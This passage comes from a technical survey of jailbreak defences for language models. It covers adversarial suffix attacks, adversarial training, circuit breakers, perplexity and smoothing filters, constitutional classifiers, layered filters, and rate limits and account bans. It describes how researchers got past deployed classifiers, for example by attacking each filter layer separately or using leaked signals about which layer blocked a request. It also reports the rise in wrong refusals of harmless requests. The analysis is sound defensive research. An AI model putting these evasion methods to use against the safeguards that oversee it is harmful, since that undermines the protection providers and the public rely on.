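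They also examined how a suffix affects activations along this direction in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of the models. With a plain harmful request or a random suffix, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With an adversarial suffix, they resembled those for a harmless request, and the parts of the model that contribute most to refusal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The test covered only one adversarial suffix on this one small model.

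*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied the same effect with 1,200 suffixes, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. GCG had optimised each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of 741 harmful requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The suffixes act mainly through the few fixed tokens that the chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's answer. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the suffix to those tokens in a sample of 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of them failed. When they copied the model's computations at those tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

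At those tokens, a strong suffix leaves the harmful request with almost no influence. Some suffixes may work on many requests because the request then barely affects how the model begins its answer. Across 350 suffixes, there was a moderate correlation of 0.55 between how much a suffix dominated those tokens and how many requests it worked on, so other things about a suffix matter too.

Ben-Tov and colleagues turned the finding into a defence by damping the strongest 1% of the influences on those tokens. In a test set where GCG suffixes had succeeded 60% of the time, they succeeded 9% of the time on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1 after damping. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But GCG had produced those suffixes without the damping in place, and an attacker who knew about the damping could search for suffixes that survive it. The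 researchers also built a version of GCG that searches for suffixes that hijack strongly, which nearly doubled the share of requests on which an average suffix worked on Gemma 2.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to fill the gaps directly. A program generates attacks against the current model, developers train the model to refuse them, and the program then attacks the improved model. In symbols, developers look for the weights θ that minimise

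the average over requests q of max over s of P_θ(harmful answer | q, s).

No program can compute the maximum over all suffixes s, so developers train the model against the worst suffixes that a search finds. The model gets no direct training against suffixes the search misses.

*HarmBench* (2024), the source of the request set used in several of the tests above, also introduced a form of adversarial training called R2D2. R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 training steps, it improved eight of them with five steps of GCG each, and it refreshed a fifth of the pool at regular intervals. Training used 20,000 GCG steps in total, about as many as 40 searches of the usual length. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

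R2D2's protection carried over unevenly to other kinds of attack. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared the model with a version of Mistral 7B that had ordinary safety training.

| Attack | Ordinary training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish suffixes) | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves readable prompts) | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
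| PAIR (a language model rewrites the prompt) | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-T (reuses prompts refined on another model) | 85.8% | 68.7% |

Bulk suffix generators could greatly reduce the compute this training needs. SALSA, the fastest one described earlier, can produce 180 suffixes in less than a tenth of a second, so developers could train on new ones at every step. Kumar and colleagues argue that adversarial training only works on a large scale, and offer their own generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, for this purpose. But a fixed generator keeps producing the kinds of suffix that worked on older models. Once the model refuses those, developers have to repeat the slow search to find suffixes that work on the new model, then retrain the generator on them.

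It is less clear whether a model trained on one generator's suffixes would resist another's. *HarmBench* appeared two months before AmpleGCG, the first of these generators, so it could not test any of them. R2D2 resisted three variants of GCG, and AmpleGCG and SALSA both learned from GCG's output, so training on suffixes from one would probably help against the other. The results for PAIR and TAP-T suggest that such training would help much less against generators that write readable prompts. Developers could test this by training a model on one generator's suffixes and attacking it with hundreds of suffixes per request from another.

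Adversarial training can also make a model less useful. The R2D2 model scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, while the ordinary model scored 7.60. But the models differed in other ways too, and Zou and colleagues put the loss from adversarial training at just over 8%. Training on gibberish could also teach a model to wrongly refuse anything that looks strange, including pasted code or a badly scanned document. To prevent this, developers would need to include harmless requests with strange strings in the training data.

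### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breaking, a defence that uses training to change the activations that arise while the model writes something harmful. The answer then breaks down into a refusal or incoherent text. They trained the model on harmful answers rather than on a list of attacks because there are far more ways to ask for a harmful answer than there are kinds of harmful answer.

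The training uses a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, and compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original. It minimises

a × max(0, cos(r_old, r_new)) on harmful texts + b × ‖r_old − r_new‖ on harmless texts,

where r_old and r_new are the activations of the two models and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from the ones that would have produced a harmful answer. The second keeps everything else as it was. During training, a falls and b rises. Many of the harmful texts are answers without the requests that led to them, so the model learns to break off however the answer began.

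On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, circuit breakers cut the success rate of GCG from 44.5% to 2.5% and of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%. On Mistral 7B with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded 11.2% of the time, slightly more often than against R2D2. PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time and TAP-T 17.5%, both far less often than against R2D2.

General ability barely changed, but the models refused more harmless requests. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, the increase for Llama 3 would mean 40,000 more wrong refusals daily.

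### Two hundred suffixes against circuit breakers

Kumar and colleagues added circuit breakers to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked it with 200 AmpleGCG-Plus suffixes per request. The attack succeeded on none of their 100 test requests, compared with 95% without circuit breakers. They then tried all 520 AdvBench requests and succeeded on 10. Across those 10, 65 suffixes worked, 43 of which were not in the generator's training data.

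The ten successes don't show that the test requests were safer than the others. If 10 requests out of 520 are breakable, a random set of 100 will contain none of them about 12% of the time. The generator may also have done better on the larger set because it had trained on 318 of those requests.

This is a very large gain for the defender, and the successes were unusually concentrated. The attack succeeded in 65 of 104,000 attempts, an average p of about 0.06%. If every request had that p, trying 200 suffixes on each would have broken about 61 requests. The attack broke only ten. On average, about 3% of the suffixes worked on each of those ten, and none worked on the other 510.

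More attempts would probably break more of them, but the data are consistent with a wide range of totals. Fitting Feng and colleagues' model, a Beta distribution of p, to these totals predicts about 22 broken requests after 10,000 suffixes each. But if each of the 510 had a p of 0.001%, 10,000 suffixes each would break about 49 more requests, even though the test would have produced only about one more success on average and could easily have produced none. These suffixes also came from a generator trained to attack the model without circuit breakers. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the ones that worked produced activations unlike any in the circuit breakers' training data. A generator trained on suffixes that already beat the defence might find many more.

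Other attacks have succeeded much more often. With up to 10,000 random alterations per request, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, compared with 94% on Llama 3.1 8B without them. The circuit breakers still helped, but they did not keep p close to zero for most requests. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded on every request.

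*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) also reached 100% by directly adjusting the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for their own version of this attack on Llama 3. The attack requires access to the model's weights, and the adjusted numbers need not correspond to any text a user could type, so the result matters most for open-weight models.

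Cygnet, a commercial model that combined circuit breakers with other protections, resisted every text-based attack in the original circuit breakers paper, which focused on single messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers spread their attacks over several messages and succeeded on 169 of 240 requests to Cygnet (70.4%).

### More reasoning before the answer

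Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could make suffixes less effective, because an agreeable opening no longer determines whether the model complies if it first writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning about the request.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, without being trained against those attacks. The attacks' success rate fell across a variety of attacks and in many cases approached zero, with important exceptions. They also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

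In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also made open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust when the researchers judged only the final answer, but less robust when an attacker could read the reasoning too. The likely reason is that each extra step of reasoning, like each repeated attempt, is another chance for the model to write something forbidden. A commercial provider can hide the reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it.

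Reasoning also seems to supplement other training more than replace it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when the model was already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training.

Tests on 2026 models don't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried 16 attacks on six commercial and other hosted models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, an attack turned a safe answer into a harmful one in about 20% of cases. But they did not vary how long the models reasoned, and the average includes older models. OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests also don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Astra's higher refusal rate could reflect any of the differences between it and GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring how much reasoning protects against bulk attacks would require sending the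 same thousand suffixes to one current model at several lengths of reasoning.

### Lower for every request, or nearly zero for some

A defence can reduce the average p in two very different ways. Suppose p is 1% for every request. Defence A cuts it to 0.1% for every request, while Defence B cuts it to zero for 90% of requests and leaves it at 1% for the rest.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken under A | Requests broken under B |
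|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

A single-attempt test can't tell them apart, but only B holds up against an attacker with thousands of attempts.

Ordinary refusal training looks more like A. It makes a harmful opening unlikely, but a strong suffix can undo that for many requests at once. Qi and colleagues' extra training seems to lower p further, but not to near zero, since GCG still succeeded on about a fifth of AdvBench requests. Longer reasoning probably also resembles A, although in some of Zaremba and colleagues' tests the success rate fell so low that p may have been close to zero. They report the overall share of successful attempts, which doesn't show how p varied between requests.

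The protection from adversarial training varies more with the attack than with the request. R2D2 made p very low for GCG's suffixes but left it high for PAIR's prompts, so an attacker can get around the defence by changing methods.

Circuit breakers come closest to B, but only against AmpleGCG-Plus. The 510 requests on which its suffixes failed may have a p close to zero for that generator and a much higher p for another. Such a difference has appeared before, when Liao and Sun's generator succeeded on nearly all of the hard requests on which all of GCG's candidates had failed.

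## Filters on prompts and answers

Besides training the model to refuse, a commercial provider can filter prompts and answers. Some filters only detect strange text, while trained classifiers classify text by what it is about. An attacker with a thousand suffixes needs only one that gets past both the refusal training and the filters, so these layers give much less protection if they miss the same attacks.

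### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes mostly look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how unlikely a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt x with t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})]).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose has low perplexity because each word makes the next easier to predict. GCG chooses tokens only for their effect on the target model, so most of them are very unlikely given the tokens before them.

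A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to score about 1,400 prompts with GCG suffixes. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except a few that still contained GCG's placeholder text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. On each of five models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes got through.

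Harmless prompts can be strange too. Alon and Kamfonas found that some short prompts, especially those with code, mathematics, misspellings or words in other languages, scored ten times higher than the attacks. Jain and colleagues' filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter version flagged 9%. They concluded that a provider could not reject so many harmless prompts outright, but could send flagged prompts for further checks.

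Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false positives by also considering length, because suffix attacks are fairly long and the strangest harmless prompts are short. Their classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. In Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter likewise worked very well against unreadable injections and poorly against readable ones.

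Perplexity depends on the average negative log probability of all the tokens in a prompt, so ordinary text lowers the score of a prompt that contains an adversarial suffix. Suppose this average is 3 for a 20-token request (a perplexity of 20) and 10 for a 20-token suffix (a perplexity of about 22,000). Together they average 6.5, a perplexity of 665. If the suffix instead follows 380 tokens of ordinary text that also average 3, the overall average is 3.35 and the perplexity is only 29. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested the stricter windowed filter mentioned above. It scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk scores too high, so the suffix in the example would still stand out.

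Liao and Sun tested AmpleGCG against a filter that scored the perplexity of whole prompts, but not against a windowed filter. With 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG succeeded on 80% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 0% for GCG and 42% for AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts. The comparison with GCG is not quite fair, because Liao and Sun adjusted AmpleGCG's prompts but not GCG's to lower their perplexity. Without the adjustment, AmpleGCG also succeeded on 0% of requests.

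An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that are both effective and unsurprising, though this was hard in 2023. The best suffixes in Jain and colleagues' adaptive tests were ten tokens long, jailbroke the model 52% of the time and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. If those two chances were independent, 17% of suffixes would do both, and at least one of ten different suffixes would succeed on a request 84% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since it was hard to optimise suffixes for both goals at once. Still, an attacker can make up for a filter that stops two thirds of suffixes by trying about three times as many.

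Attackers also got better at searching for suffixes that pass perplexity filters. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) used a simplified task in which a model only had to avoid writing the word "purple". Its perplexity filter separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts perfectly, but suffixes designed to pass the filter had much lower perplexity than natural prompts. If a provider measures perplexity with a public model such as GPT-2, attackers can run the same check themselves and send only the suffixes that pass, so the filter uses up none of their attempts.

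### Altering the prompt and checking shorter versions

Gibberish suffixes often stop working after a few characters change. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this by making several copies of the prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and getting an answer to every copy. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. According to *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025), the aim is to make an adversarial string unlikely to survive intact while the request keeps its meaning.

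Suppose a suffix still works on an altered copy with probability r. With an odd number of copies, m, the defence fails when more than half of them are jailbroken, which happens with probability

the sum over j > m/2 of C(m, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(m − j).

With 11 copies and r at 20%, the defence fails about 1.2% of the time. SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee is a calculation of this kind, based on the assumption that a suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed, which limits r. The guarantee does not cover a readable jailbreak that survives a few typing errors. Many of the successful prompts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* were already full of random changes to letters and capitals.

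The guarantee also covers only one attempt. SmoothLLM changes different characters each time, so an attacker can resend the same prompt and get a new set of random changes. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 69% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 make it almost certain. A provider could prevent this by choosing the changes based on the prompt, so that identical prompts always get the same changes. But an attacker with a suffix generator can make many different prompts, and each one gets its own set of changes.

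Erase-and-check, another defence from 2023, avoids this problem because it involves no randomness. It removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter judges any version harmful, the defence blocks the prompt. When an attacker adds a suffix of d tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter recognises that request as harmful, adding a suffix of up to d tokens cannot prevent the prompt from being blocked.

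This guarantee holds for every suffix up to a set length. If the filter recognises 99% of plain harmful requests, a suffix attack can succeed on at most the other 1%, however many suffixes the attacker tries. The guarantee does not cover longer suffixes, or requests that the attacker rewords or puts into a cipher. To cover text inserted in the middle of the prompt, the filter must check many more versions of the prompt.

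Even for suffixes, a limit of 20 tokens means 21 checks per prompt, and each check could block a harmless prompt. With a false positive rate of 1% per check, 21 independent checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower because the versions being checked are so similar, but shortening a harmless prompt can also make it look harmful. For example, if a programmer asks how to kill a child process, removing the last word leaves a question about how to kill a child.

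### Classifiers trained from written rules

Suffixes leave the harmful request in plain words, so a filter can ignore the gibberish and look for the request. Anthropic trains classifiers to do this using a constitution, a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

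*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turns the list into training data. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each category, both harmful and harmless. Programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors supply ordinary harmless prompts so that the classifiers don't learn to block everything. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new data.

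The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the prompt before the model answered. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and after each token estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could therefore see the text as it was written, but some harmful text could reach them before the estimate crossed the threshold. In one test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and for a time this looked like a successful universal jailbreak.

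In one test, 183 active participants tried to break a prototype filter for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, though Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. But the prototype was far too strict for real use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

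An improved version, built on a smaller model and trained to block chemical weapons information, raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few for Anthropic to rule out chance. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

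### A week of public attacks

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by the chemical weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it and had more than 300,000 chats with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. The system held for the first five days. On the last two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's method to be borderline universal.

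The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated people who kept triggering them. However, a real attacker could continue for more than a week.

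The software developer Simon Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help at nearly every step. They also counted partial successes in the prototype test. When they combined all the jailbreaks each participant submitted, the best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions.

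If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting the answer needed for each step of a ten-step project, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind, which they call illustrative, to argue that the classifiers could make long projects far less likely to succeed. The independence assumption is doubtful. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with successes in more than 30 reports for the easiest and four for the hardest. Attackers can also share what they find, so the best individual's score may understate what a group could achieve. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for organised attackers, who don't need one method that works on every question.

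### Reading the prompt and answer together

Anthropic's later tests exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a long text, or get the model to answer in code words that meant nothing without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such attacks make the model less capable, some much more than others. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a hard science test, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another.

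Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This made the code words much easier to spot but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they put a cheap classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because each led to a second check instead of a refusal. They note that OpenAI also puts a cheap classifier first, but uses it to detect sensitive topics rather than attacks.

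In the final version, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

Training a probe to work during an answer is hard because the labels describe only complete exchanges. If a harmful answer begins with a harmless introduction, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag similar introductions in harmless answers too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get z̄_t, and weight each position's training error in proportion to exp(z̄_t). Positions with low averages get little weight, so the probe can score the introduction as safe and still learn from the harmful part. The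 averaging also prevents a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs against paid attackers. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

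| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

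The final version is far cheaper to run. Anthropic says it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. How much it reduces false positives depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic. Against that design, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less.

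The evidence that the final version is harder to break is also weaker than it looks from the rates, because attackers found only one vulnerability in that version. If it were no safer than the old one and every query had the same chance of finding a vulnerability, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems would still split 13 to 1, or more in the final version's favour, about 15% of the time. The three newer designs had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. Even this comparison is rough, because the attackers' questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

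Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. They found none for the third design either, but expert attackers outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. When one group of testers finds no jailbreak, this may therefore reflect the limits of their methods more than the robustness of the system.

### What two layers add up to

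If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If the misses have a positive correlation ρ, the formula for two layers gives a much higher share.

| Correlation (ρ) | Attempts that pass both filters | Chance of a pass in 100 attempts | Chance in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 10% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 40% | 99.4% |
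| 1 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If the two filters' misses have a correlation of even 0.1, 11 times as many attacks get through as would if the misses were independent. The last two columns assume that every attempt has the same chance of passing both filters. The model may still not answer a prompt that passes both.

Two filters can have correlated misses even if they have no direct connection. Suppose both catch every attack in English but miss 10% of attacks in a language that was rare in their training data, and a tenth of all attacks are in that language. Each filter then misses 1% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within the rare language, both filters miss 1% of the attacks in that language, or 0.1% of all attacks. This is ten times the 0.01% estimate from multiplying their overall miss rates.

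An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only that language, and 1% of attempts will then pass both filters, a hundred times the naive estimate. A provider therefore can't use a correlation measured on past attacks to predict how the layers will do against someone who searches for their shared weaknesses.

Sharma and colleagues measured real layers on a sample of the attacks from the prototype test. With safety training alone, 14% succeeded. Adding a prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an answer classifier cut it to 0.5%, so the answer classifier stopped three quarters of the successful attacks that the prompt classifier had missed. They don't report how the answer classifier did alone, so we can't tell from these figures how far the two classifiers' misses overlapped.

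Cunningham and colleagues tested the overlap more directly on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The formula would predict the better protection, since the probe works from the protected model's activations and the other classifiers work from the text.

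Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. The tests on open-weight models give some reason to doubt this, because adversarial suffixes can make the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one. Such suffixes are harder to search for without access to the weights, but an attacker who makes many attempts could still find one by chance.

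### An open test of layered filters

Outside researchers can't examine most commercial filters, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built their own system from open-weight models. They used one classifier to screen prompts to Qwen3-14B and another to screen its answers. Each classifier had to be smaller than the model it protected, as it probably would be in a commercial system. They set the thresholds so that every version refused 15% of harmless prompts. No ordinary service could refuse that many, so the test favoured the defence.

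Several specialist safety models did badly. The best classifier was an ordinary Gemma 2 model prompted with instructions and a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, which Google made by giving the same base model extra safety training. Three standard attacks, including a version of Best-of-N, were tested on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent purpose. Each attack made many attempts per request, but none got anything past the Gemma 2 system.

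McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack that targeted each layer separately, and it succeeded on 71% of the same requests. When they developed the attack on a different set of classifiers and transferred it to the Gemma 2 system, it succeeded on 33%. A developer who tested the system only with the standard attacks would have reported a success rate of 0%.

The stronger attack depended on knowing which filter had blocked each attempt. Suppose one variant in 1,000 gets past the prompt filter, and one in 1,000 gets past the answer filter. If attackers learn only that an attempt failed, they may need around a million attempts to find a combination that passes both. If the system reveals which filter blocked the attempt, they can get past the prompt filter in about 1,000 attempts, keep what worked, and get past the answer filter in about 1,000 more, so the second filter only doubles their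 work.

In practice the separate solutions can interfere with each other. On the unprotected model, McKenzie and colleagues' attack worked less well than one of the standard attacks, because the material added to fool the classifiers sometimes made the answers worse. That loss was small compared with the attack's gain against the filters.

McKenzie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's API revealed which component had blocked a request, and that attackers could work this out for GPT-5 from differences between responses. They recommend making every refusal look the same, whichever layer produced it, and running all the checks even after one has blocked the request, because a faster refusal can reveal an early block. These changes would also make it harder for honest users to understand why a request was blocked. They wouldn't stop the transferred attack, which doesn't need this information.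 To counter that attack, McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to train their classifiers on private data and not to release them or closely related models.

The researchers' answer classifier read only complete answers. They doubt the transferred attack would work against a classifier like Anthropic's, which checks an answer as the model writes it and so reaches the harmful part before any text designed to fool it.

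### Every system broken, at a rising cost

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated search by the UK AI Security Institute defeated two deployed classifiers, though it raised many flags. The search took 660,000 queries and $330 to defeat Anthropic's classifier for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 800,000 queries and $210 to defeat OpenAI's prompt classifier for GPT-5. In the public test of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, 339 people together had about half as many chats in a week.

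The low price doesn't include the months the team spent developing the search. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, while an ordinary account would probably have been banned after so many flags. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers was in late November 2025, just before the company began its month-long trial of the final *Constitutional Classifiers++* design. Davies and colleagues don't say which version they defeated, so the result may not apply to that design.

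In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. But the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Davies attributes the increase to deliberate work by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

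The effort needed to find a jailbreak has risen unevenly. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological weapons requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The comparison over time involves only two models, and the team broke the first with a public attack it already knew. But the institute's methods improved over the same period, so the extra hours may understate how much the defences improved.

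Needing seven hours of expert work will stop most casual users, but it is a much smaller obstacle to a group that wants a universal jailbreak, which it can reuse or pass on. The institute's 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that the effort required was still low for cybersecurity, though its testers had more information than a real attacker would. Automation reduces the effort further once someone has written the program. The attacker must still make many queries, but the flags they raise don't hinder the attacker unless the provider acts on them.

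## Rate limits, prices and account bans

Refusal training and filters lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Providers can also lower N, the number of attempts, by limiting how fast each account sends requests, charging for each request and closing accounts that are repeatedly flagged. These controls do not change p, so their value depends on how many attempts an attacker needs.

### How many attempts a rate limit allows

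If an attacker has A accounts and each can send r requests a minute, the number of attempts in t minutes is at most

N ≤ A × r × t.

In *ThinkTrap*, a paper on overloading AI services, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give ten requests a minute as a typical commercial cap. They point out that such a cap stops a flood of requests but permits slow, steady querying. At ten a minute, one account can send 100 suffixes in ten minutes and 14,400 in a day. The table shows how long some of the attacks described earlier would take at that rate.

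| Attack | Attempts | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA's suffixes, for one harmful request | 100 | 10 minutes | under a minute |
| Random changes to letters and capitals, for one harmful request | 10,000 | 17 hours | 10 minutes |
| Search for a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's classifier | 660,000 | 46 days | 11 hours |
| Search for a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's prompt classifier | 800,000 | 56 days | 13 hours |

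Some accounts have much higher limits. Davies and colleagues ran both classifier searches, and they report running the one against OpenAI on 6–7 November 2025. If they made all 800,000 queries in those two days, they averaged about 280 a minute.

A rate limit only delays an attacker who is willing to wait. To keep the number of attempts low permanently, the provider has to cap total requests or close the account.

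Lowering N helps most when other defences have already made p very small. If p is 0.01% for every request, cutting N from 1,000 to 100 reduces the attacker's chance of success from 9.5% to 1.0%. The same cut helps much less when p is higher and many requests are easy. In the simulated example from Feng and colleagues, where p averages 9% and varies widely, it lowers the success rate only from 89% to 73%.

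### What an attempt costs

Providers usually charge API users by the token, and more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose the prices are $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A 100-token prompt that gets a 100-token refusal then costs 0.3 cents, so 100 attempts cost 30 cents and 10,000 cost $30. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens before it refuses, and the provider charges for those tokens too, 100 attempts cost about $5.30. Longer reasoning makes an attack more expensive as well as less likely to succeed, but the price is still low.

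Real attacks have cost even less. Davies and colleagues paid about 5 cents per 100 queries to attack Anthropic's classifier and 3 cents per 100 to attack OpenAI's. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 attacking GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per harmful request, or about 6 cents per request.

A few dollars will not deter a criminal who hopes to collect a ransom. To make 100 attempts cost $1,000, a provider would have to charge $10 per attempt, which would drive away its ordinary customers.

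Some attackers use other companies' accounts or API keys, so those companies pay for the requests. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some hackers appeared to be using other companies' AI accounts and API tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes extortionists who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even at ten requests a minute, an attacker could send about 300,000 requests in that time.

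### How bans raise the price

Bans can make an attack far more expensive. If a provider flags each failed attempt with probability f and closes an account after k flags, an account lasts for k/f failed attempts on average.

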